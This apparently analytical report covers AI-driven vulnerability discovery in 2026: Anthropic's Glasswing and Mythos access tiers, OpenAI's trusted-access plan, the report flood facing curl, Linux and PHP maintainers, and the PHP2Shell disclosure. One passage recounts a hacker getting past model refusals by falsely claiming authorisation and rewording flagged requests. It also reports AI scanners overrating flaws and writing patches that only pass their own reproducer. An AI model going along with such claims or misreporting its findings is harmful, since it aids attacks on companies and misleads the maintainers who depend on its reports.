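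Garrity's argument about quality is better supported. Among flaws whose severity both Claude and the maintainers had rated, Claude rated 91.5% high or critical, while the maintainers gave those ratings to 51.3%. Duplicates in the ledger rose from two to more than 1,600 between September and November. *Anthropic's Glasswing Finds Many Security Flaws Yet Delivers Few Fixes* (Poireault, 2026) reports that the volunteers who maintain curl, a tool for transferring data, had rejected 19 of 34 reports by early November. One project can't establish the error rate for all 680 projects, but 94.2% clearly isn't the share of reports that maintainers will find useful.

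Garrity also points out that attackers are known to have used only two of the 442 flaws, and he takes this as a sign that Anthropic exaggerated the danger. But the number doesn't show that, because it could be low either because the flaws were unimportant or because coordinated disclosure worked as intended and got them fixed before attackers learned of them.

In *Anthropic's Project Glasswing Update*, the security writer Bruce Schneier found it odd that almost none of the flaws had patches, objected to having to take Anthropic's word for the details, and denied that Mythos was better than other models at finding vulnerabilities. The ledger gives some of those details, but only for flaws whose disclosure period has ended. As for Mythos's ability, Mozilla found 271 flaws with it, more than ten times as many as it had found with Claude Opus 4.6 in an earlier version of Firefox. Because Mozilla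 used the models on different versions, some of the difference may come from the code or from how hard Mozilla looked.

### Does a head start help if fixes lag?

For early access to prevent an attack, users have to install the fix before attackers get a comparable model.

GLM-5.3's weights were released about 20 weeks after Mythos Preview was announced. In May, Anthropic said that maintainers took two weeks on average to patch a serious flaw the model had found. The true average is probably longer, because the programme was only six weeks old and the slower patches weren't finished. Verizon found that organisations took a median of 43 days to fully install an urgent patch. These times add up to about eight weeks, which suggests that a typical organisation could have fixed a typical serious flaw before the weights were released if the flaw was reported within about 12 weeks of the announcement.

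Most of the findings did spend the summer in a queue. Garrity's September figures, from less than two weeks after that release, show 421 fixes against 26,153 findings. Anthropic's knowledge of the unfixed flaws doesn't make anyone safer, though it adds no danger unless someone leaks the list. Anthropic's advantage also shrinks every time someone else finds one of the flaws. Garrity counted 18 findings that the maintainers had fixed before Anthropic's report reached them.

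Software makers that search their own code do much better. They don't need to convince a stranger that a flaw is real, and they employ people to fix it. Companies using Claude Security, a tool that scans a customer's code and suggests patches, fixed more than 2,100 flaws in the tool's first three weeks, with a model that was already public. Anthropic says this was fast because the companies were repairing their own code, while open-source fixes usually depend on volunteers. The head start has probably helped the partners' own products most. Many people use those products, but outsiders can't count the fixes.

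In October Anthropic (2026) conceded that "we haven't yet achieved a sufficient reduction in cyber risk". By then it had more than 29,000 findings and said it had too few people to check them. It launched OSS Scanner, a free service that lets open-source maintainers request a scan and judge the results themselves. This takes findings out of Anthropic's queue but moves the work of checking them to the maintainers.

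Anthropic also plans to cut its usual 90-day disclosure period to 30 days for serious flaws starting in January 2027, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Says It Fixed More Than 18,000 Internal Security Issues* (2026). A shorter period makes sense if attackers with their own models are likely to find the same flaw within weeks. But some maintainers had asked Anthropic in May to send reports more slowly because they needed more time to write patches, and a shorter deadline won't give them that time.

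### OpenAI's case for wider access

OpenAI's April plan reads as a reply to Glasswing, though it doesn't mention Glasswing by name. It rejects limiting capable models to "a very small number of approved partners". OpenAI argues that criminals will use whatever they can get, and that models already available help them with much of their work. It expects advanced hacking skills to spread around the world whatever American companies do. It concludes that the best use of a temporary lead is to equip as many trustworthy defenders as possible, including local governments, banks and software suppliers.

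OpenAI uses Trusted Access for Cyber to decide whom to trust. The lowest tier is for ordinary users who want to make their own code safer, and the highest is for organisations that can protect many others. A user's tier depends on their identity, what they want to do, how well they secure their own systems and how many people their work would protect. As the model becomes more capable or refuses less, users have to accept more conditions, such as identity checks, legal declarations, a duty to report abuse and closer monitoring. They may use the model for defensive work but not for destructive or malicious activity. If OpenAI detects abuse, it can lower a user's tier, reduce their quota or cut them off.

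Many small hospitals, schools and water utilities couldn't run such a model even if they qualified. OpenAI plans to reach them through security contractors, industry bodies and programmes that CISA supports. In June it announced Patch the Planet, a project with the security firm Trail of Bits to improve open-source software.

Anthropic limited access because it believed no company, itself included, had safeguards strong enough to stop people from misusing a model like Mythos. Releasing one anyway could let almost anyone attack flawed software cheaply. This argument is weaker where criminals already have the skills the model would provide. OpenAI pointed out that existing models already help criminals, but that doesn't show that a much stronger one would give them little extra help.

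The slow pace of fixing complicates both positions. Giving the model to more people who only search for flaws would have made the queues of unfixed flaws longer. But the model worked best for people who fix their own code, which favours giving it to more of them under something closer to OpenAI's plan, at least for companies with programmers to spare.

### Anthropic opens the door wider

In June, Anthropic released Fable 5, a public version of its strongest model that blocks hacking work that could serve criminal purposes. In August, Anthropic's *Bringing the cybersecurity capabilities of Claude Mythos 5 to more defenders* (2026) described a way to share the results of the unblocked model, Mythos 5, without sharing the model itself. Mythos runs a fixed task in the background of a security product, and the customer gets a list of suggested patches or an alert but can't ask the model for an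 exploit. This lowers the risk of misuse but doesn't remove it, because a patch or a description of a flaw can still help someone attack an unpatched copy of the same software.

On 6 October, Anthropic merged Glasswing into an older program for vetted security workers. Anthropic's *Expanding the Cyber Verification Program* (2026) announced three tiers, all with access to the Mythos models, and moved Glasswing members to the highest one. The conditions below come from *Cyber Verification Program* (2026), Anthropic's guide for applicants.

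| | Defense Access | Red Team Access | Specialized Access |
|---|---|---|---|
| Typical work | Responding to break-ins, analysing malware, checking suspected flaws | Authorised test attacks, writing exploits | Authorised test attacks on critical systems such as power grids |
| Who may apply | Organisations and individuals | Organisations | Organisations |
| Approved users | No default limit | Up to 75 | Up to 25 |
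| Target time for a decision | Two days | Two weeks, currently longer | None |

An individual applicant needs a paid account and a passport or similar document, and may have to take a live photograph. An organisation gives its registration details and confirms that it protects its accounts properly. For Red Team Access, it must also carry out background checks and provide evidence of its work, such as professional certificates or credit for finding a published flaw. Anthropic reviews applications for Specialized Access together with the US government.

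Members of every tier may not use the models for extortion, mass destruction of data, physical damage or attacks that take a service offline. Anthropic normally logs members' use of the models to look for misuse. Unless Anthropic separately approves their work for clients, members may use the models only on their own organisation's systems or to search independently for flaws that they report to the product's maker.

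By October, both companies offered graded access, with stricter checks for riskier work. In April, a volunteer maintainer could apply only through a special programme, but can now expect an answer in two days.

### Who is left out

A small firm may have nobody who knows how to use an approved account. Products that return only patches or alerts matter more to such firms than the tiers do, provided the firms can afford them and someone installs the patches.

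Volunteer projects have received plenty of offers of help. Besides OSS Scanner, Anthropic created a $35 million fund in August for groups that help to secure open-source software. But the fund consists of credits for using Claude, as did the original $100 million, which was far larger than the $4 million in cash. Overworked maintainers can use credits to find flaws and draft patches, but credits don't pay them for the time they spend reviewing the drafts.

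Poorer countries have had the least say. All eleven named launch partners are American organisations, and OpenAI wants to extend its programme to "trusted democratic allies and partners". A hospital in a country outside that group has to rely on fixes from suppliers such as Microsoft and the Linux developers. Those fixes don't help with local software that no partner uses, or with old machines on which the hospital can't install them.

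At present, the companies that sell the models mostly decide who gets access. Axios' *Anthropic and OpenAI are now cybersecurity's kingmakers* (2026) describes selective access as a new source of power over the security industry, where success used to depend on talent, data and infrastructure. CrowdStrike and Palo Alto Networks had Mythos in April, and a competitor without it had to explain to customers why its product was worse. Anthropic suggested at the launch that an independent body might eventually take over this kind of work.

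### Uren's objection

In *Open-Weight Model Advances Make the Mythos Debate Moot*, Tom Uren (2026) thinks the argument about who should have access misses the point. He wrote in June, after the cybersecurity agencies of the Five Eyes, the intelligence alliance of the United States, Britain, Canada, Australia and New Zealand, had warned organisations to prepare for faster attacks. He argued that open-weight models were already good enough for ordinary hacking and that their safeguards were easy to remove. He called keeping dangerous models from bad actors "an unwinnable battle", and wanted governments to prepare for a world in which everyone has a Mythos-level model on their desk.

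Uren's main example is a hacker in Addis Ababa who broke into at least 14 companies with the help of Claude Opus 4.5 and GPT-5.2. He gave the models vague instructions, and they researched the targets and wrote much of the code. He told them the companies had authorised the attacks. In more than 1,000 sessions, GPT-5.2 flagged one violation and Opus 4.5 flagged nine, and each time he reworded the request and carried on. Uren concludes that nobody can tell criminal hacking from legitimate testing without knowing what the user intends.

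That example is a good argument against relying on a model to judge requests by their wording, but a weaker one against early-access programmes, which were designed for this problem. The hacker only had to claim that he had permission. To get Red Team Access, he would have needed a registered organisation, evidence of past work and confirmation that someone with authority over each system had approved the test. A determined criminal can forge documents or take over a member's account, but this hacker was careless enough to leave his CV on the server and might not have managed either.

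Uren was also early, since no open model came close to Mythos at writing exploits until GLM-5.3, two months later. Anthropic had never assumed that it could keep the skill to itself, and its April announcement said defenders needed to hurry because the skill would spread. A two-month delay helps if someone uses it to fix software, as Mozilla did, but it does very little for a project that hasn't yet received its report.

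Uren's description comes true within months for any given level of skill, and restricting Mythos Preview today would do little to stop someone who can download a similar model. But hosted models have since improved. Members of Anthropic's programme can now use Mythos 5.2, so the companies must again decide whether to restrict access to skills that open models don't yet have. Uren's preferred policy, better security across government and business, would help in either case, and an organisation can start on it without waiting for Anthropic or OpenAI to approve an application.

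## curl, the Linux kernel and PHP: volunteer maintainers facing more reports

Reports of flaws in an open-source program go to the same few people, whether they come from a Glasswing partner or a hobbyist with a copy of GLM-5.3. These maintainers, many of them unpaid, have to decide whether each flaw is real, how much it matters and how to fix it. Three projects that much of the internet depends on have had to change how they handle reports: curl, a tool and code library for transferring data; the Linux kernel, the core of the Linux operating system; and PHP, a programming language behind a large share of websites.

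### The end of curl's bounty

Daniel Stenberg has led curl for almost thirty years and has worked on it full-time since 2019. He estimates that curl has thirty billion installations, in phones, cars, printers and kitchen appliances. No company owns the project, and a small group of maintainers handles its security reports.

curl used to offer a bug bounty, a reward for anyone who reported a real flaw. Once chatbots could write a plausible report in seconds, people began sending in flaws that didn't exist, hoping that one would pay. LWN, a Linux news site, describes what Stenberg tried. He made reporters declare whether they had used AI, and after three or four honest answers people stopped admitting it. He banned reporters, but they could open a new account the next day. Public shaming worked better, though not well enough. The project ended the bounty in January 2026. TechRadar's *Curl will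 stop bug bounties program due to avalanche of AI slop* quotes the notice, which blames the reward for giving people "too strong incentives to find and make up" problems.

The false reports soon mostly stopped. *High-Quality Chaos* (Stenberg, 2026) dates the change to March, when curl returned to the reporting platform HackerOne after trying GitHub. The share of reports that described real vulnerabilities recovered to about 15 or 16%. Better models probably explain more of the change than the end of the bounty does, because reports to the kernel's security team improved at about the same time, as did reports to dozens of other projects in a poll that Stenberg cites.

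### Better reports, more work

Maintainers can discard a false report once they recognize it, but a correct one requires further work. *curl up 2026 summary* (Stenberg, 2026) lists what each report requires: verifying the claim, judging its importance, writing a patch, finding the change that introduced the flaw, writing an advisory, and discussing all of this with the reporter and the rest of the team.

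By May, reports were arriving four to five times as fast as in 2024, at more than one a day. On one Thursday that month, a public holiday, curl received 18 within 24 hours. Stenberg (2026), in *[Daniel's week] May 18, 2026*, compares that to two months' worth of reports two years earlier. He was already working more than his usual 50 hours a week, and for the first time his wife told him she was worried about it. In the spring he had thought curl might publish close to 50 CVEs in 2026, and in May he raised that estimate to at least 60. By mid-November the project had confirmed 81 vulnerabilities.

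Almost all of them were minor. Stenberg complains that models try strange combinations of curl's options until something unexpected happens, then report it as a vulnerability, even if no real program would use that combination. The models can show that the behaviour occurs, but they are bad at assessing whether it could hurt anyone. When someone scanned curl with Mythos for him in May, the model listed five "confirmed" vulnerabilities, and the maintainers agreed with one. An engineer from Trail of Bits, working with OpenAI, spent a week on the code and raised 22 issues. By 12 June, curl was treating one of them as a confirmed vulnerability, according to Stenberg (2026), in *[Daniel's week] June 12, 2026*.

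The largest batch came on 5 November, when Anthropic's OSS Scanner sent 45 claimed vulnerabilities in a single e-mail. Stenberg reports in *curl on OSS-Scanner* that the maintainers accepted five, all of low severity. Another 36 were ordinary bugs, three weren't bugs at all, and one was completely wrong. The scanner had found real mistakes in 41 of 45 cases, but had mislabelled most of them as vulnerabilities. The maintainers accepted so few partly because curl had recently become stricter about what it calls a vulnerability. Stenberg is wondering whether to stay in the programme if the findings remain this trivial.

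He can't safely ignore them, though. On 15 September an Anthropic researcher using the same scanner reported a flaw that could, under rare conditions, let a malicious server take control of a program uploading data to it. The maintainers confirmed the flaw within hours and brought the next release forward by two weeks. The flaw was only the third since 2021 that curl had rated high severity (Stenberg, 2026, *Twenty-two pending curl vulnerabilities*).

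In July, curl's maintainers accepted vulnerability reports only from paying customers. They rested, reviewed features that had been waiting for months, and remembered why they liked the work. Stenberg thinks the break may have been the project's best decision in a long time, and several other projects copied it. No emergency occurred, but that was partly luck. If someone had found the September flaw on 1 July, the report would have waited a month, during which anyone with a similar model could have looked for the same flaw.

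### The kernel's security list

The Linux kernel has far more developers than curl, but its reports used to go through one private mailing list read by a small security team. Willy Tarreau, who works on kernel security, says the team received two or three reports a week about two years ago (quoted in Willison, 2026). Over the following year that rose to perhaps ten a week, and the whole increase was AI-written junk. Since the start of 2026 the team has received five to ten a day. Most of these were correct, and the team had to bring in more maintainers.

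Tarreau also said that every day, two people using similar tools were reporting the same bug, which he had never seen before. Slashdot's *Linus Torvalds* reports that by May, Torvalds, who created Linux, was calling the list "almost entirely unmanageable". People on the list spent their time forwarding messages to the right person or explaining that the bug had been fixed a month earlier.

Tarreau spent much of the year rewriting the kernel's reporting guide. *Documentation* (Tarreau, 2026), a patch from early May, proposed that anyone using AI should send a short plain-text report, stick to facts they could verify, and test whatever the tool produced. Torvalds merged the most recent rewrite in late November.

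### What maintainers ask of reporters

The new rules mostly move work from the maintainer to the person who sends the report. Suppose that in one morning Millrace, the invented web server, receives six reports of its missing check, each several pages long.

A reproducer, meaning code or instructions that trigger the problem, is the quickest way to check whether a report is true. For Millrace, this would be a short script that starts a fresh copy of the server, sends the unusual request and checks whether a private test file comes back. A maintainer can run it in about a minute. If no file comes back, the reporter has to explain why before anyone reads further. The Linux kernel documentation's *Security bugs* also requires the exact version affected, because many reports concern bugs already fixed in newer versions. It does not treat a problem as a security bug if nobody can reproduce it.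 This is too strict, since some real flaws depend on rare timing, but it gives maintainers a clear point at which to stop.

Reproducers used to limit the number of reports as well, because writing one took skill. Stenberg says it now takes a prompt or two. Requiring a reproducer still filters out imaginary flaws, but not the 36 ordinary bugs in his November e-mail, many of which came with a working one. For those, the reporter has to show that the bug gives an attacker something they shouldn't have. The kernel's developers publish a threat model, which describes what the kernel is supposed to protect and from whom, and ask reporters to have their AI assistant read it before writing anything.

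Next, Millrace's maintainers have to notice that the six reports describe the same mistake. They keep the clearest one, close the others with a pointer to it, and write one fix. Matching the reports is tedious when they are worded differently and cite different lines of code. On a private list, only the recipients can do this matching, because reporters can't see one another's messages. If the fix is already public, a reporter can search for it first and may never send the duplicate.

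Under the kernel's guide, reporters should also include a tested patch and identify the earlier change that introduced the bug. Tarreau reasons that many AI tools are better at writing code than at evaluating it. Even a wrong patch saves time, because it shows where the reporter thinks the mistake is. If nobody can test a fix because testing requires rare hardware or a nearly extinct network protocol, the guide suggests that the bug probably isn't a security issue.

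The kernel still has a private channel, which it reserves for bugs that are easy to exploit and threaten many users, according to Pogorelec (2026), in *Linux kernel rewrites its security bug reporting rules*. People who are unsure may still use it. A newcomer must now send one report and wait until someone confirms that it is in good shape before sending another, according to Rudra (2026), in *Ignore Linux Kernel Maintainers for 7 Days, Face Consequences*. If the maintainers ask a question and get no reply for seven days, they will probably drop the report. These rules should discourage people from using a tool to send many reports they can't explain.

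The Linux kernel's developers don't want private reports about files that nobody has changed for a year and only one person maintains, such as drivers for very old hardware. When reports of bugs found by AI piled up for one such driver, vme_user, the maintainer Greg Kroah-Hartman deleted it.

### Fixing flaws in public

Both projects have also given up some of the secrecy that coordinated disclosure had relied on for decades. The kernel's developers require reporters to treat a bug as public if AI helped find it. Reporters post the fix to the open mailing list with a description that leaves out how to exploit the bug. They send the full report and the reproducer privately to the maintainers, with a pointer to the fix.

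curl decides by severity. Since 26 October, people have had to report low and medium flaws in the project's public issue tracker, and only high and critical ones stay private. Stenberg couldn't have used the kernel's criterion, because every one of the hundreds of reports that curl had received in recent months involved AI.

The kernel's developers argue that secrecy "would protect nobody", because several researchers tend to find the same bug at once, often on the same day, and attackers can run the same tools. The daily duplicates support this for some bugs, but the guide applies it to every bug that an AI helped to find, including one that took an expert and an expensive model three weeks. Publishing the fix for that bug shows attackers where to look, and Lee's Firefox exploits, at about $1,000 per release, suggest that writing an exploit from there costs little. An embargo would help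 only if the maintainers used the time to prepare a release, which they would do for a serious flaw.

curl's rule therefore seems better to me for a project that can judge severity quickly. It kept the details of the September flaw private for the four weeks until the fixed version came out, although Anthropic had found the flaw with AI. The rule does expose users to minor flaws for longer, and Stenberg admits that this gives "bad people" a slightly longer opportunity. In return, outsiders can check the assessment, help with the fix and look for similar mistakes before the release. Over 90% of recent submissions were quickly recognizable as less than high. The kernel may have less choice, because sorting reports by severity was the job that had overwhelmed its security team.

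Stenberg also considered ignoring low-severity flaws. He decided against it because reporters can appeal within the CVE system, and if curl's maintainers refuse to assign a CVE number to a real vulnerability, somebody else will. Every company that scans its software for known CVEs would then ask the maintainers about it anyway.

### One engineer for PHP's volunteers

curl and the kernel at least have people who do this work full-time. Many libraries written in PHP have one or two volunteers, and some have no active maintainer at all. A report to such a project may go unread, and even a project with a team can let a fix stall, as PHP did in 2024 with one that would matter in the PHP2Shell case.

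The PHP Foundation mainly uses donations from companies and individuals to pay developers who work on the language. In May 2026 it set up an Ecosystem Security Team to help other maintainers of PHP software. A grant from Alpha-Omega, a Linux Foundation project that funds open-source security, pays for one full-time post for six months. The Foundation's board gave the job to Volker Dusch, one of the release managers for PHP 8.5. Community volunteers assist him, and the grant can also pay for work that he and the volunteers can't do.

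The team checks incoming reports, passes on the real ones and arranges their disclosure. In an emergency, Dusch acts as a go-between whom both the researcher and the maintainer can trust. The team also helps projects get access to AI tools for finding and fixing flaws, and teaches maintainers to use them. It has promised to respect how much work a maintainer can take on. If a project has been abandoned, the team is supposed to find a solution, which might be a new maintainer or persuading users to switch to something else.

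Sharing staff this way makes sense because skill at judging reports carries over between projects. Someone who has read two hundred AI-written reports will spot an exaggerated one faster than a volunteer who sees three a year, and can recognize when the same mistake appears in ten libraries. But the specialist doesn't know each library's code, so the maintainer still has to approve the patch. And one person can't do this for all of PHP. The grant also requires Dusch to plan for what happens after six months, which would be around November if the period began with the announcement. In late October, Stenberg expected the reports to keep coming for at least several more months.

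### How well AI repairs code

The queues might shrink if models could also write the fixes. DARPA, the US military's research agency, tested this idea in its AI Cyber Challenge, which ran from 2023 to 2025. *SoK* (2026), a systematic analysis of the contest, describes it as the largest competition so far for systems that find and repair flaws without human help.

For the final of the AI Cyber Challenge, the organisers planted 70 flaws in copies of real open-source software. The seven competing systems together found 54 (77%) and patched 43 (61%), according to Trail of Bits' *AIxCC Main Stage Presentation*. They therefore patched about four in five of the flaws they found. The Record's *AI Cyber Challenge winners at DEF CON 2025* (2025) reports that competitors found 37% in the semifinal a year earlier. In the final, a patch took 45 minutes on average, and each successful task, such as demonstrating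 a flaw or patching it, cost about $152.

The systems also found 18 real flaws that nobody had planted. DARPA's *AIxCC results* credits the teams with 11 patches for real flaws. Trail of Bits' figures show that all 11 were for Java programs, and that the teams patched none of the six real flaws in C programs. Six is a small sample, but the result may matter for curl and the Linux kernel, which are both written mainly in C.

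Models have improved a great deal since then, and the evidence from 2026 comes from projects that use them every day. In BPF, the part of the kernel that runs small programs inside it, AI-written fixes outnumbered bug reports in the version developers were preparing in November, according to Tom's Hardware's *Linus Torvalds says that AI fixes drove most of the progress*. People who would once have reported a bug were apparently sending a fix instead. Slashdot's *Linus Torvalds Wonders If Linux's AI-Prompted Patch Flood Has Peaked* (2026) reports that Torvalds thought the same month that the worst of the flood might be over.

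curl's experience is more mixed. Various AI tools led to between two and three hundred bug fixes there in the eight to ten months before May. But when Stenberg's team went through the patches that OSS Scanner had suggested in November, only some were almost exactly right. More often a maintainer had to work through the long report and write the fix. These are results from one old, heavily polished program in which the easy bugs are gone, so an average project might do better. They are also a stricter test than DARPA's, because the people who judged the patches will have to live with them.

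### When a wrong patch passes

A tool can check its own patch by rerunning the reproducer to see whether the attack now fails, then running the project's tests to see whether everything else still works, but a bad patch can pass both checks.

In Millrace's case, a model might write a patch that rejects only the exact request in the reproducer script. The script would then report success, but a slightly different request would still get the private file. Or the model might reject every unusual request, which would close the hole but also cut off an old program that a hospital uses to fetch its forms. The project's tests wouldn't reveal the damage because they contain no unusual requests, which is also how the flaw survived for four years. Or the patch might correctly fix one function while the same check is missing from another twenty lines further down.

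The last problem is common enough that people now search for it systematically. Stenberg describes "an army of AI-using researchers" who examine each fix that curl announces, looking for similar mistakes and for anything the fix missed. He began handling minor flaws publicly, partly so that these researchers would check the fixes before a release.

Errors are hardest to catch when the model is wrong about what the code is meant to do. The one completely wrong report from OSS Scanner recommended replacing curl's correct behaviour with an inferior one, which would have created the vulnerability the report warned about. If the same model had also written a test for its patch, the test could have contained the same mistake and passed.

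More reviewers help, whether they are people or programs. Several groups of kernel developers hold back a fix until it has passed their automated tests, and an automated reviewer called Sashiko also reads the patches on the public mailing lists. A patch sent privately misses these checks at first, which is another reason the kernel's developers want fixes in public. At curl, AI reviewers regularly catch mistakes in proposed changes. Stenberg uses them in addition to human reviewers, who know which strange behaviour users rely on.

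### Paying for people's time

Someone has to pay for the hours spent reviewing reports, or a volunteer has to donate them. Some companies that use curl buy support contracts, which let Stenberg and a few others work on it full-time. But every company that uses curl benefits from a fix, whoever paid for it, so each has a reason to let the others pay. No new customers signed up during the July break, when only paying customers could count on an answer. Stenberg says he envies projects that once shipped a catastrophic bug, because some of them got money and full-time engineers afterwards. He expects no such help for curl. The law won't force a solution for volunteers either, because the EU's Cyber Resilience Act gives open-source bodies lighter duties than manufacturers.

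Governments can pay for things that benefit everyone but that no single customer wants to buy. Germany's Sovereign Tech Agency, a public fund for open-source software, paid for a security audit of PHP's core in 2025. An audit is easy to fund because it has a clear beginning, end and price, but it also produces another list of flaws. When a model can produce such a list for a few hundred dollars, public money would do more good paying salaries to the people who have to work through it. The Alpha-Omega grant paid only one salary, for half a year.

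AI companies mostly give model credits, which cost them less than the same amount in cash and bring in new users. Anthropic's $35 million fund of credits would pay for around 230,000 successful tasks at the DARPA contest's price, and probably more at today's. Open-source projects have too few people to review nearly that many. Curl's maintainers still had 11 of the 41 real bugs from OSS Scanner's e-mail left to fix when Stenberg wrote about them.

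A company that searches for flaws can also lend its staff to the project. Aisle, a security firm, has found 35 published vulnerabilities in curl over the past year or so, more than anyone else ever has. Its employees check what their AI tools find and have written several dozen changes to curl's code. Stenberg, who has publicly criticized nearly every other kind of report, says his experience with Aisle has been entirely positive.

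## PHP2Shell: a coordinated disclosure under pressure

On 21 October 2026, PHP's maintainers released fixes for two critical flaws, known as PHP2Shell, that could let an attacker run commands on a web server without logging in. By some estimates, PHP runs on more than 70% of websites. The flaws were part of the wave of critical vulnerabilities known as "Black October". Researchers had reported them in August, and close to a hundred companies had secretly prepared for the release, but the news leaked two days before the planned date.

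### Two years without a fix

The security firm Quarkslab audited PHP's core in 2024. The PHP Foundation's *PHP Core Security Audit Results* (2025) reported that PHP's developers had addressed every issue the audit identified. While fixing one of them, though, a developer had noticed signs of another bug. PHP limits how much memory each request may use. If a request reached the limit at a certain point while PHP was building data, PHP could leave the data half-built and later treat it as valid. The team discussed a possible exploit in theory, but nobody found a practical one, and other bugs were more obviously dangerous.

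The security team drafted several fixes but couldn't choose between them. According to *A structural failure* (Constantin, 2026), one would have broken existing programs, another would have given attackers a new way to knock servers offline, and a third would have forced changes to thousands of extensions that other people maintain. The team made decisions by consensus and feared shipping the wrong fix. The few developers who understood this part of PHP also had other work, so the repair stopped and restarted for months. The PHP Foundation's *Today's PHP Security Release, and How We're Strengthening PHP Security* (2026) calls the delay "a structural failure" and attributes it to the team's decision-making and lack of resources.

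Some delay was reasonable in 2024, because any of the fixes was certain to do damage, while nobody knew how to carry out the attack they would prevent. But the decision to wait depended on the attack being hard to build, and AI models made it easier even though the code stayed the same. Other projects have probably set bugs aside for the same reason. Asking a current model to attack each of those bugs would be an easy way to learn which ones can no longer wait.

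### Calif's demonstration

In 2026 the Foundation began using AI to look for flaws. It worked with Alpha-Omega to scan PHP with Claude Mythos, and it enrolled PHP in OpenAI's Patch the Planet, under which the security firm Calif started an audit on 30 July. Soon afterwards Calif e-mailed Volker Dusch, the Foundation's security engineer, to ask for an urgent meeting. Barnes (2026) recounts in *Volker Dusch on the PHP RCE Vulnerabilities and Disclosure* that Calif had a small exploit running against a test copy of PHP, and that once the security team saw it, everyone agreed it was real.

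Calif reported the flaw on 11 August, and OpenAI independently reported the same underlying mistake that day. Wiz, a security company owned by Google, reported further ways to attack it on 24 August, and OpenAI sent more on 18 September.

Both PHP2Shell flaws concern what PHP does when an error interrupts a request. One is the memory problem from 2024. The other could leave PHP pointing at memory from an earlier request, which a later request might then use. A successful attacker could run commands with the web server's permissions, then steal passwords or move further into the network. Attackers might also read passwords and keys from PHP's memory without running any command, which many security tools would miss, according to Alspach (2026) in *5 Things To Know About ‘Critical’ PHP Vulnerabilities Exploitation*. Wiz took over test sites built with WordPress, Drupal and Joomla, three popular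 programs for running websites. Because the mistake was in PHP itself, even a page that only displayed "Hello World" could be vulnerable, though the details depended on the server's setup.

Wiz says the vulnerable code had been in PHP for more than a decade, and that one researcher using frontier models did in a week what would have taken a world-class team months. Wiz sells security products, so it benefits if customers find this alarming, but the flaw's history supports its account. In 2024, PHP's own experts suspected that the memory problem was exploitable but couldn't show how. Some of the progress since then may have come from greater attention, because several firms were studying PHP closely in 2026.

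AI helped less with the repair. The Foundation uses models to check reports and to group those that share a cause, but people work on every patch. Dusch credits three of the Foundation's full-time paid developers with spending days and nights in PHP's C code. The same mistake could occur in many places, and if they missed one, PHP would need another release.

### Telling a hundred companies

PHP publishes source code, but most people install a version that someone else has packaged. The fix had to pass through Linux distributors such as Debian, Ubuntu and Red Hat, then the ready-made server images that developers download, and then other images built on those. If PHP had released the fix without warning, the packagers would have started work at the same time as the attackers. The security team therefore gave distributors the patch early, under an embargo.

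OpenAI and Wiz contacted the large cloud hosts that the PHP team didn't know. The team also worked with companies such as Cloudflare that sell web application firewalls, which inspect requests before they reach a website and block suspicious ones. These companies could add rules against PHP2Shell before release day to protect customers who were slow to install the patch.

The early warning protected many people, but it was hard to keep a secret shared with so many companies. If each of a hundred companies has a 99% chance of keeping a secret, and their mistakes are independent, the chance that all of them keep it is about 37%. Staff at these companies were also handling many other secrets. Chainguard, which sells software images with known flaws removed, says that by October it had been working through hundreds of disclosures a day for three months.

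The first sign of trouble came on 17 October, four days before the patches, when Amazon recorded an attempt to exploit the flaws. Amazon didn't announce it until the day after the release, according to Greig (2026) in *Reports of PHP bug exploitation attempts grow*. The attempt might have come from an attacker who had found the flaws independently, someone who had heard about them from a company on the list, or a researcher testing an exploit. Word was already spreading by then, as one of the original researchers had told Chainguard on 16 October that something was coming in PHP.

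### The last 23 hours

At about 15:00 UTC on 20 October, the two CVE numbers began circulating on forums and social media. The posts gave the wrong release time and a severity of 10.0 instead of 9.2, but no technical details. One came from a user of the forum Hacker News who wanted to warn people that an urgent PHP release was coming. Tom's Hardware's *Devastated forum user who accidentally broke the PHP news embargo comes clean* reports that the user hadn't known about any embargo and apologised. Other people had also leaked the news.

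The Foundation moved the release from 22 to 21 October. It didn't release the fix immediately, because distributors were still packaging it and many users would have had no easy way to install it.

Around 20:00, Calif accidentally published a video that showed its exploit working against several targets and revealed more about the flaws. Calif deleted it, but copies were already circulating. *PHP says AI review of critical bugs first sparked alarm in August* (Greig, 2026) reports that the Foundation believes the video sped up other people's attempts to write exploits. About two hours later, a request that looked like an exploit reached a decoy server that the security company OffSeq runs to attract attackers. This was about sixteen hours before the patch, according to OffSeq's *PHP2Shell in the wild* (2026).

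Chainguard published images containing the fix at 07:41 on 21 October, without waiting for the other distributors. PHP released its patches at 14:00. InfoQ's *PHP Patches Two Critical RCE Flaws That Were Already Under Attack* (2026) describes how people who ran servers spent the day working out whether they used PHP, where to get the new version and how to tell whether they had installed it. Companies and governments took hundreds of websites offline. In *How the security community found the PHP flaws but stumbled*, Krazit (2026) wrote that "they almost pulled it off", referring to the attempt to keep the discovery secret, and considered the discovery in some ways a model for cooperation between researchers and AI companies.

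### Chainguard's six hours

Dan Lorenc, Chainguard's chief executive, defended the early release on LinkedIn, and *Chainguard Broke the php2shell Embargo* (Barnes, 2026) sets out his account. Chainguard found the flaw on 16 October, the night of the tip, with its own tools, a frontier model and a basic prompt to look for bad vulnerabilities in PHP. It received the full details the next day and helped to test the fixes. Lorenc says that by the evening of 20 October, several other companies in the disclosure group had confirmed seeing exploits in use. He concluded that the flaw was easy to find, too much was already public, and attacks had started. He says that the rules for coordinated disclosure allow early release once there is evidence of attacks, and that Chainguard gave the fixed images to everyone, including non-customers.

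Nils Adermann, a board member of the PHP Foundation, replied that nobody had confirmed any exploits and that the companies had reported only probing and attempts. He also says Chainguard acted without communicating with the PHP team, while Lorenc says he notified the group immediately. Barnes points out that neither says exactly who was told and when.

The Foundation complains that Chainguard exposed everyone else. Anyone could compare the fixed program with the old one to see what had changed, while Debian and Red Hat users still had no fix to install. Dusch says attackers can now develop an exploit from even a compiled program much faster than before.

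Adermann seems to be right about the facts, since two days after the release experts still knew of no successful attack. But waiting for a confirmed attack means waiting until someone has been harmed. Barnes objects that someone is always probing, so no embargo could last if probing were enough to end it. That is true of ordinary probing, but probing for a flaw that is supposed to be secret is more worrying, because it suggests that the flaw has leaked. By that evening, though, everyone knew it had leaked, and the probes didn't show that anybody had a working exploit.

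Lorenc's point about how easily Chainguard found the flaw is stronger. Chainguard knew to look in PHP, which made the search much easier, but after the CVE numbers leaked, attackers knew to look there too. This is a good reason to release the fix to everyone as soon as possible, but a weaker reason for one company to go first, because most PHP users couldn't easily switch to Chainguard's images that morning.

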